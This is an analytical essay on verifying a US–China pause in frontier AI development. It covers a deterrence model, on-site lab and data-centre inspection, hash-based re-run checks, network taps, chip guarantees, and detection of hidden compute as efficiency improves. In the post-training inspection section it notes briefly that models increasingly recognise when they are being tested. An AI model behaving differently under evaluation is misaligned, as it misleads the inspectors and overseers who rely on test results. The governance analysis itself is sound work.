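In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the rival always discovers cheating after a fixed time. Real inspectors might find it early, late or never. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, allows for this in a model of two countries that pause capability research but continue safety research. Each country's payoff is

- C if both keep the pause,
- T if it cheats and its rival does not respond in time,
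- R if both race, and
- S if it waits while its rival advances.

Gan assumes that T > C > R > S, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The response window w is the time within which a discovery still lets the other country restart and restore an even race. Monitoring intensity m is the average rate at which inspectors would find a violation in progress, so the chance that they find it within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). A country keeps the pause if that is worth at least as much as the gamble of cheating:

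C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × R + e^(−mw) × T.

Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w.

Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. Each unit of monitoring costs each country η. The countries pay this whether or not they cheat, so it does not appear in the condition above, but it does affect whether they join. They will do so only if C − ηm is at least R, which sets a ceiling on monitoring:

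m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Suppose T is 10, C is 6, R is 2 and η is 1 for both countries, with time in years. The ceiling is 4 findings a year, and the logarithm is ln(8/4) ≈ 0.69. With a six-month window (0.5 years), m must be at least 0.69/0.5 ≈ 1.4 to deter cheating, well below the ceiling. With a window of about eight weeks (0.15 years), m must be at least 4.6, which is above the ceiling. Inspections that good would cost more than the agreement is worth, so no agreement is feasible. The shortest workable window is 0.69/4 ≈ 0.17 years, or about nine weeks.

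Deterrence in this sense can leave a country poorly protected. At 1.4 findings a year, inspectors would take almost nine months on average to discover a violation, and a cheater would have an even chance of getting through the six-month window. A government tempted to cheat would hold back only because it would lose as much by failing (6 − 2) as it would gain by succeeding (10 − 6). In Gan's main example, a cheater at the deterrence threshold would succeed 68% of the time. To limit the chance of successful cheating to 10% in the six-month example, a government would need ln(10)/0.5 ≈ 4.6 findings a year, which is above the ceiling. If the other government valued victory more than expected, the minimum level of monitoring would neither deter it nor reliably catch it.

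The victim must also be willing to respond. If a race had become so dangerous that waiting was better than restarting (S > R), the threat to restart would not be credible, and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In Gan's main example, the lagging country is six months behind a leader that has halted development. At first, about 81% of its progress comes from learning from the leader's work, but it has less left to learn as it catches up. Catching up therefore takes 12 months, which Gan treats as the time the leader has to respond.

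Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year, since additional chips bring diminishing returns. A secret project that starts later has the same distance to cover but covers it faster. With T at 3.2, C at 2.5, R at 1.0 and η at 27, the ceiling on monitoring is 0.056 findings a month, and the model gives these results:

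| Months since the pause began | Window in months | Findings needed per month | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement fails once the window is shorter than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. The gap in capability has not changed by then, so a government that watched only the gap would miss the growing danger. A fixed deadline for inspectors can also become too slow. A requirement to detect cheating within a year would be adequate on the first day of the pause, but a country that started cheating 12 months into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, so inspectors who detected it after ten months would meet the requirement but be too late.

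How long the agreement can last depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The limit falls to 10.9 months if a country needs two months to restart after a discovery, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six. If both countries verifiably do the same safety research, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable, and the limit rises to 25.5 months.

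Closely matched countries have less time to respond to cheating. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, but was still six months behind and relied only on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement to hold at the baseline cost. A wider lead gives the leader longer to respond, which complicates the finding by Roussel and colleagues that a mutual pause is easiest to sustain between equals. American chip controls could therefore help an agreement with China as well as strain it.

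Gan's model may make the window too short in one respect, because it assumes that the cheater secretly runs its normal research programme with all its usual compute. If inspectors were watching most of the cheater's data centres, it would have to use a much smaller hidden supply and would catch up more slowly. The model also takes the production of new chips as given, but governments could limit production so that the window shrinks more slowly.

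It is also unclear whether catching up would be decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader. But the leader restarts on schedule, overtakes the follower again and, in month 39.6, becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The 12-month window would be the right one only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, perhaps for a military or cyber operation.

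### Which inputs can be measured

Governments could measure several of the quantities that set the deadline for detection. Chip sales and factory output show how fast compute is growing, although a secret stock of chips is harder to count. Company records would show how long models stay internal before release. Governments could also have one team hide a project and time how long inspectors take to find it. Drills would show how long a paused developer needs to restart.

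The payoffs are much harder to measure. Companies' accounts might give rough estimates of α and β, but no comparable record shows what a government would gain from winning. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the hazard, and safety research has no agreed unit for g. C, T, R and S are calculated from values for survival and strategic control, which Gan says were chosen without evidence to guide them.

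The result depends heavily on these values. The main example gives a race a 40% chance of catastrophe and a mutual pause 10%. Gan also tries the risks from the paper's simulation, which are 80% for a race and 2.3% for a completed 36-month pause. An agreement can then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before that, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to cheating. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, cooperation brings so little benefit that the agreement can hold for only the first few days. The claim that growing compute shortens the window is much better supported than any of the dates.

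All these models also assume that evidence of cheating is clear. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that suspicious behaviour can range from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. Inspectors might raise false alarms, and the accused government would dispute real ones. Each month spent arguing about the evidence leaves less time to respond, just as late detection does. In Gan's main example, a two-month delay in responding shortens the agreement's life by eight months, so the parties would gain a lot by agreeing in advance what evidence justifies a response.

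## Checking declared laboratories and data centres

What inspectors can see determines how soon a government notices cheating and how good its evidence is. They can see most at declared sites, which are the laboratories and data centres that a party has disclosed and opened to checks. Experts disagree about whether inspectors could verify a slowdown even at these sites with existing methods, or would have to wait years for new technology.

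Choussat and Khoja argue in their AI Frontiers essay that governments could start now by placing inspectors inside the companies. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that rules on what data centres compute are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort.

These answers rest on different assumptions about secrecy, so they conflict less than they seem to. The Oxford report deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including governments that insist on protecting their secrets and a treaty that covers military and intelligence uses of AI. Choussat and Khoja would let inspectors read those secrets. A government that accepted this could have fairly detailed checks soon, while one that refused would have to wait for better technology or settle for simpler rules.

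*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November, discusses three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The first appears to cover human inspection, the second to cover records that an inspector can test, and the third to cover monitoring devices, shared data centres and chips with built-in guarantees.

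### Inspectors inside the companies

Under Choussat and Khoja's plan, which they call whole-lab inspection, the United States and China would each send inspectors to the other's frontier AI companies. The inspectors could visit offices and data centres, question staff, and have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and measurements of chip use. Companies already keep most of these records to manage their compute and archive their research. AI agents would search the records for possible violations, and the inspectors would follow up in person.

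To find a forbidden training run, inspectors could sort a company's computing jobs by size and examine the code behind the largest. Records of these jobs would also show whether each one was training a model or using one. For post-training, inspectors could see which skills the training data and tasks were meant to improve, and could then allow training for medical diagnosis, for example, but forbid training for AI research.

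Inspectors would also measure how much a model improved during post-training, but this evidence is weaker. Nobody can reliably predict how changes in training will affect a model's abilities, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a catalogue of 28 ways to check limits on research. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. An unexpectedly high score would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

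The volume of material would also make inspection difficult. When METR examined one week of activity at OpenAI, there was so much to read that it left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Scher adds that foreign inspectors would need to confirm that the automated review covered all the relevant code, and that the AI doing it was competent and hard to deceive. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors might direct the company's own agents. Agents from outside would be safer, since a company that wanted to cheat could tamper with its own.

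Companies could make inspections easier by registering their research plans in advance. An unregistered project would then be a violation whatever it contained, which would avoid some arguments about whether a particular experiment was allowed. Scher also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way. This would be cheap, but he thinks it would fail against a highly competent cheater.

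Inspecting a whole laboratory needs no new invention, and parts of it have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But those inspectors work for the plant's own government, and evaluators embedded at AI companies are there because the companies invited them. Admitting a rival state's inspectors to a frontier laboratory would be a much larger step, and governments have not yet worked out who would choose the inspectors, what they could copy and how they would report.

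Harack and colleagues think checks by people are too unreliable to support an agreement alone, but useful because governments could set them up quickly. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view of interviews and whistleblowers, whose value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Automated research could weaken these checks, because a company that needed fewer researchers could keep a violation secret among fewer people.

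Either government could also withdraw its consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) classes such inspections as "access-dependent", because the suspected country has to let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as itself a violation, so the other party would not have to prove what was happening inside.

### What nuclear inspectors could see

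Supporters of inspection often cite nuclear arms control. Choussat and Khoja argue that inspectors can certainly check work logs in Shenzhen and Silicon Valley, since they were able to count warheads in Siberia and North Dakota.

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted extensive inspections of their nuclear forces. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Each country could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Each could also station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The START treaty of 1991 extended inspections to long-range weapons, and its successor, New START, allowed each country 18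 inspections a year from 2011.

But these inspectors learned much less than inspectors of a whole lab would. Under New START, they chose a missile and counted the warheads on it. The host could cover the warheads, so inspectors could confirm the number without learning anything about the design. Under the INF Treaty, the owner could remove a missile's warhead and guidance equipment before destroying the rest.

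Counting chips in a data centre is roughly equivalent to counting missiles, since an inspector can do it without reading any code. The count shows how much the owner could compute, but checking a limit on post-training requires knowing what the chips are doing. A data centre can also switch from a permitted use to a forbidden one far faster than an army can build and deploy missiles, so occasional visits would leave long periods unchecked. Unlike counting missiles, inspecting training methods risks leaking them, because inspectors can remember what they read.

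*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of AI verification would be no worse than those successfully managed in nuclear arms control. One preparation is to develop secure, affordable ways to check AI hardware without exposing private information. The other is to build an incomplete inspection system early, with legal powers that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. The nuclear precedent therefore supports starting with inspectors, but it doesn't show that governments can do without the privacy technology that Choussat and Khoja consider optional.

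### Whether trade secrets leak anyway

Whole-lab inspection would expose most of what a company knows. Choussat and Khoja reply that this would change little, because AI companies already leak information. Researchers move between employers, publish papers and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat systems. Foreign intelligence services can recruit employees or break into networks. Scher partly agrees, writing that important algorithmic ideas are often small and hard to secure, and that corporate security is unlikely to keep out a well-resourced state.

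The argument is much weaker for other kinds of secret. Anyone who copies a model's weights has a working model without having to repeat the training. Inspectors could do most of their work without downloading weights, so an agreement should probably forbid them from doing so. Customers' data and military applications involve the secrets of people and institutions outside the company. Inspectors might also learn how a company's networks and data centres are connected, which would help their government attack those systems later.

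Leaks also take time and are rarely complete. Scher estimates that if the leading developers stopped publishing and leaking their methods, others would have to rely on open research that is perhaps several months behind. The American lead over China is short enough that immediate access to American companies' methods could remove much of it. Chinese companies also have fewer good chips, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead comes from secret methods.

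Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* reports that American authorities have accepted and amplified companies' accusations that Chinese developers stole their models. The accusations support the claim that secrets leak, but the authorities' response suggests that American officials would resist giving Chinese inspectors access to more secrets.

A halt would make it more tolerable for inspectors to see some technical secrets, since nobody could openly use a new training method while training was forbidden. A government that cheated could still use it, as could anyone who resumed development when the agreement ended. Giving inspectors broad access would make violations at declared sites harder to hide, but it would also give a secret project elsewhere more technical knowledge to use.

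In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to calling any verification system "trustless". Each government would still have to trust the inspectors and the equipment, and trust the other side not to use inspections for spying. Scher suggests a compromise in which an AI screens a company's code and gives inspectors only its findings, for example that a program contains a new training algorithm. Inspectors would see much less, but both governments would have to trust the screening system.

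### Inspecting data centres and switching them off

Inspecting data centres exposes less than inspecting laboratories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is a review by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI. According to MIRI's summary, inspectors would count the chips, look for signs of tampering, check the site's security and install cameras, and governments could start almost immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

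Inspectors can use a chip count to work out the most training a data centre could do, but not whether its chips were training a model or only running one. Large training runs require chips to exchange data very quickly, so inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between them. They could also measure power use and network traffic. If the owner let them observe typical jobs first, they would learn which patterns to expect from permitted work.

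These methods reveal little about the content of the work, but they are easier to fool. MIRI thinks it is hard to make indirect measurements reliable when an owner is trying to deceive the inspectors, especially as training methods change. These measurements would be a poor check on post-training, because a model may spend much of that stage attempting tasks, which looks much like ordinary use.

Where such doubts remain, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require owners to switch the chips off and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off. Compliance with this rule is probably the easiest to verify, since an idle cluster uses far less power than a busy one and inspectors do not need to see any code. But switching the chips off prevents ordinary use as well as training, so everyone who relied on them loses access.

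The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists several things that outsiders could verify now or soon, including how much compute there is, where it is and how it is divided between training and inference. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level combines short-notice inspections with hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception. According to the framework, this level is not yet feasible. Inspectors could therefore begin work soon, but a government that expected a determined rival to cheat should have limited confidence in what they found.

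### Records that inspectors can re-run

Proof-based methods would let inspectors check the content of a computation without reading all of it. They depend on cryptographic hashes, which are short strings calculated from data such as a section of training code. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work out the data from the hash alone. A company can therefore give an inspector the hash of a record and keep the record secret.

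A check would proceed as follows:

1. While its chips work, the company saves records of the code, data and results, and gives the inspectors a hash of each.
2. The inspectors later choose some of the records at random.
3. The company supplies the originals to a secure computer, which confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The computer repeats that part of the work and compares the results.

Repeated computations rarely match exactly, because different machines round numbers slightly differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore accepts small differences. The paper divides training or inference into blocks, and a computer can check each block using only the state of the model at the block's edges. Several computers can check different blocks at once, so nobody has to repeat an entire training run in order.

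Random checks can be surprisingly efficient. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and its owner secretly uses 1,000 of them for a month, which is about enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP. One per cent of the chip time then has a false record. If inspectors check n equal pieces of chip time at random, the chance that they find at least one false record is

1 − 0.99^n.

With 300 checks, the chance is about 95%. If the owner used only 100 chips, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The calculation assumes that the records cover all the chips and that every false record fails its check, and neither is easy to guarantee.

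If the assumptions hold, inspectors can add up the recorded work to find the size of a training run, and can tell training from use. They could also check whether post-training used the code and data that the company declared, but this would not settle whether those data are permitted. Scher says that more research is needed on how to prove which data a developer used to train a model, and that forbidden improvements in data might be hard to define in a treaty.

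Researchers have also found ways to reduce the computation these checks require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method for confirming a model's output by examining only a fraction of the network's nodes, the units that make up the calculation. The paper uses a more elaborate test than picking one node at random and checking it against its inputs, because that is not enough.

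Both papers concern a customer who wants to confirm that an AI provider did the work correctly. A rival government has a harder task, because it must also confirm that the provider did no other work. The provider's own records can't establish that, however accurate they are, so inspectors need an independent source of information about what the chips were doing.

### Monitoring devices and a jointly trusted data centre

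Inspectors could get evidence from a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The inspectors would receive only timestamped hashes of the traffic. If they later challenged the company, it would have to show that its declared work accounted for the traffic. Power meters could provide a further check, since the declared work should also account for the energy the chips used.

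Somebody must then examine the original data without learning a company's secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. The company would send its data there encrypted. Computers inside would check the data against the earlier hashes and run the agreed tests, and only the results would leave. If the system worked as designed, inspectors could learn that a training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP, or that a company's post-training data passed a test, without seeing the model or the data.

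*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes running these tests on site so that confidential data never leaves, even encrypted. Each side would rely on devices it had made itself, and several devices would repeat each calculation so that a faulty or rigged one could be identified. Guards and cameras would have to protect the wiring, because the draft assumes that no available seal or sensor can fully protect unguarded equipment from a capable state.

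Most of this equipment could be much simpler than an AI chip, and engineers could add it to existing data centres. Harack and colleagues think these devices might take only months of concentrated work to design, build and install, but they say the difficulty and cost of using network taps at scale are still unknown. The design target in the working draft is for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware under inspection, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has yet shown that this is achievable.

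False alarms could be as troublesome as missed violations. A record might fail a check because the company cheated, because a cosmic ray changed a number in memory, or because the testing software had a bug. Inspectors might examine millions of pieces of work a day, so even rare errors would cause many false alarms. The working draft recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which errors are common. The parties would also need a procedure for revealing more information until they could identify the cause of a failed check. Occasionally, a person might have to look at the secret data.

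Automated tests also work only for rules that a program can apply. A program can add up FLOP much more easily than it can decide whether an experiment advances general AI capabilities. As Baker and colleagues emphasise, even perfect evidence that a company obeyed a technical rule would not show that the rule made AI safer.

### Guarantees built into chips

Some leading AI chips already support confidential computing, which lets a chip process data in a protected area and produce a signed record of the code it ran. Two governments could agree on a program, run it on a company's private model and receive only the result. They could use this to check which model was running or whether a job was a training run, and in principle to test post-training data. Harack and colleagues consider confidential computing one of the two most promising foundations for verification because much of the hardware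 already exists.

The security of confidential computing is much less certain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that it can support some verification now but is unlikely to resist every method available to a state. MIRI doubts that current chips are secure enough for this purpose. The protection was not designed for cases where the chip's owner, its manufacturer and their government might cooperate to deceive an inspector.

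Manufacturers could design better safeguards into new chips, but they would probably need help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. The new chips would then take several years to make up a large share of the world's supply. Rival governments would also struggle to trust them. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a government could not be sure that the chips it relied on had no hidden functions.

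Experts disagree about hardware verification between states. The estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

### How far the technology has come

Engineers have begun to test some of these ideas. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot in which the company is combining network taps with repeated computation on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has an interest in the success of the equipment it develops, but published failures should give outsiders a fairer picture than a company's own demonstration.

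A verification system that works on one rack may still fail in a data centre with 100,000 chips, many kinds of work and an owner who wants to cheat. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends building a "fully verifiable data center" and starting government research programmes on verification. Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* also calls for the US government to speed up verification research, so that it could restrict the riskiest kinds of automated AI research if it had to.

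Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on the remaining problems. They therefore propose six largely independent layers of verification: chip features, network taps, other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A cheater would have to defeat all of them at once. Their analysis covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it gives less assurance about the much smaller runs that a limit of 10^24 FLOP would forbid.

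Neither the American nor the Chinese government would be convinced by the other's tests alone. Each would want to examine the equipment and try to defeat it, which is one reason Shih and colleagues discuss how the two countries could conduct verification research that both trust. The two governments could start with a small data centre that handles no sensitive work, where a failure would do little harm and neither side would have to reveal a frontier model.

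## Finding hidden projects as they need less computing power

Checks at declared sites cannot detect chips kept elsewhere. A government that planned to break a training limit would have good reason to use an undisclosed site, so its rivals also need ways to find hidden capacity. The difficulty depends mainly on how many chips a violation takes, and that number keeps falling.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten split the enforcement of a compute limit into three problems:

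- Chips at monitored sites must not do forbidden work. The paper calls this preventing escape from the control regime.
- All newly made chips must go to monitored sites, so that nobody acquires them without oversight.
- Governments must find existing chips that nobody has declared, which the paper calls detecting hidden capacity.

The survey finds that as violations need less computing power, detecting hidden capacity is the first problem to become unmanageable. Escape and acquisition involve chips that inspectors already know about, and governments have a drastic last resort for each. They can cut the power to a monitored data centre if inspectors can't tell what it is doing, and they can halt chip production if new chips can't be tracked. But they can't shut down a data centre they haven't found. Yet the eight proposals in the survey pay more attention to escape than to hidden capacity.

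The survey covers only technical feasibility, not whether the United States or China would accept the closure of a data centre or chip factory, or how each would check the other's domestic enforcement.

### Counting the world's chips

Inspectors could count new chips by watching SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only three makers of the high-speed memory that AI chips need, as well as TSMC and ASML. They could also watch the plants that package memory and processors together, a step that TSMC dominates. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. One might become feasible if much simpler chips were enough for a violation, but it would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

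Chips already sold are harder to account for. The paper uses data from Epoch AI to put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these with more work, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

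A chip may lack a known owner only because a small company bought it legally, so the figure is not an estimate of smuggling. It does roughly limit how large the biggest hidden cluster could be, but even a thousandth of the chips without known owners could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to catalogue large data centres, but these house only 15% of the chips. The catalogue deliberately leaves out smaller sites, so a government with legal powers could locate a much larger share.

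The total computing power of the world's AI chips has also grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. If 1% of those chips went missing, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half.

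If governments tracked every new chip from the day an agreement began, the stock of undeclared chips could no longer grow, and inspectors would have to find only those that already existed. Each quarter of delay adds to the number they would have to find.

### How small a data centre outsiders can find

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that a satellite can see. The table shows how detection changes with size. The times assume that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed.

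| Size in H100s | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | What outsiders can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | 7 hours | Difficult to conceal, though not impossible |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | 3 days | Satellites can usually find it by its cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | 29 days | The cooling resembles that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | Nothing distinctive from outside |

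Detection becomes much harder as a data centre shrinks from 10,000 chips to 1,000. A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which few buildings of that size have. Below about 5 MW, cooling towers are uneconomical. The evidence for 10 MW as the limit for detection is thin. It comes from a single open analysis, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones.

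Electricity records become less useful at about the same point. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, unlike most businesses. An older estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Investigators could check that many one by one, though they would also have to rule out smelters and cryptocurrency mines. Millions of ordinary American businesses have loads similar to that of a 0.1 MW data centre.

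Some methods, unlike satellites, also need the suspected country's help. A government could refuse to hand over electricity records or to open its airspace to surveillance flights. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise must be close to the building, so they can confirm a suspicion but are of little use in a search.

The sizes in the table are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is trying to hide its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can, but outsiders can't know how small.

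A higher limit than MIRI's would therefore be easier to enforce. With 10,000 H100s, a secret run as large as Grok 4's would take about four years, so a cheater who wanted to finish sooner would need a site that is difficult to hide. But a higher limit would protect people only if runs below it were harmless, and that becomes less likely as developers learn to do more with the same compute.

### Why the same capability needs less compute

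Better data and model designs account for part of the drop in computing power needed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on fairly easy tests. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

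Frontier models use millions of times more compute than these, and the rate may differ for them. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. But many algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). The gains leading companies measure may therefore overstate what a hidden project with few chips could achieve.

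Post-training can make a model much more capable without new pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen data, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

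Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also reports a speed-up on three of four broader measures, starting around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The fourth measure, which showed no speed-up, gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

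A hidden project could start from a model with published weights and skip pretraining. The draft treaty caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP, which 100 H100s would reach in about a month. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a limit on new pretraining could come too late to prevent this.

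Weaker developers can also save compute by distilling stronger models, and hidden projects could still do this if a halt left existing models in use. Larsen and colleagues warn that if companies kept discovering better algorithms that a limit barred them from using, those algorithms could leak or be stolen.

AI systems are now speeding up the search for better methods. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, argues that under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual researcher there can do. More code doesn't guarantee better training methods. But much past progress in training data came from trying different datasets and measuring the results, and Patel and Han think automated AI research could greatly speed up this work.

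### How quickly a fixed limit loosens

Suppose that training becomes three times as efficient each year, as MIRI assumed for its draft. After t years, a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what would have taken

3^t × 10^24 FLOP

with the methods available when the agreement began. That is 3 × 10^24 after one year, 9 × 10^24 after two and 2.7 × 10^25 after three. To keep the limit as strict as it was at the start, governments would have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years. A thousand H100s could do that much in three days.

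The number of chips that a dangerous project needs falls at the same rate. If it takes 10,000 H100s today, it will take 1,000 in 2.1 years and 100 in 4.2. Satellites could probably find such a project now, but within about two years its equipment would look like an ordinary building's. Newer chips shrink the site further. Each TPU that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter was equivalent to two and a half H100s, and the shipments totaled the equivalent of about 2 million H100s.

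The newest pretraining data suggest that progress may have become much faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in METR's analysis of these data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, 7.1 times as fast.

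Turning this into a rate of efficiency requires some strong assumptions. Suppose that equal falls in loss always require the same multiple of compute, that the slower fall corresponded to a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, and that better methods explain the whole acceleration. Efficiency would then be growing by

3^7.1 ≈ 2,400-fold a year.

At that rate, a permitted run would match Grok 4 in about ten months, and a project that needed 10,000 chips would need only 1,000 after three and a half months.

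This is almost certainly far too high, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research all at once, along with more compute. If so, the steep fall was a one-time catch-up and should not continue at the same rate. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

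Less than a year of data from one company is too little to settle the question. The table compares the rate from small public models, the rate MIRI assumed and, as an illustration, twice MIRI's pace, which would mean a ninefold gain each year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a run of 10^24 FLOP is equivalent to after two years | Time for the chips needed to fall tenfold | Time until a permitted run matches Grok 4 |
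|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.6 years | 9.7 years |
| 3-fold (MIRI) | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 9-fold (illustration) | 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 year | 2.8 years |

These rates exclude gains from post-training and from copying stronger models, so the limit would probably loosen faster than the table suggests.

A limit on loss would still apply as developers need less compute, because it restricts the result of pretraining. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies use perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. But the limit would miss gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Inspectors would also need access to a model to measure its loss, so the limit could help to pace declared companies, but governments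 would still have to search for hidden projects by looking for chips and people.

### Restricting research, and what it costs

If governments could slow the improvement of training methods, dangerous projects would stay large enough to find for longer. But research is easier to hide than training. Scher cites a study that found about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100 chips to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would need more chips to learn which of its discoveries were useful.

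Scher's June 2026 catalogue lists 28 ways to check compliance with restrictions on research. Of these, 8 are aimed at covert projects, 12 at declared organisations and 5 at the use of declared chips. The other 3 are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading. He ranks the mechanisms only within each group, based on his informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks.

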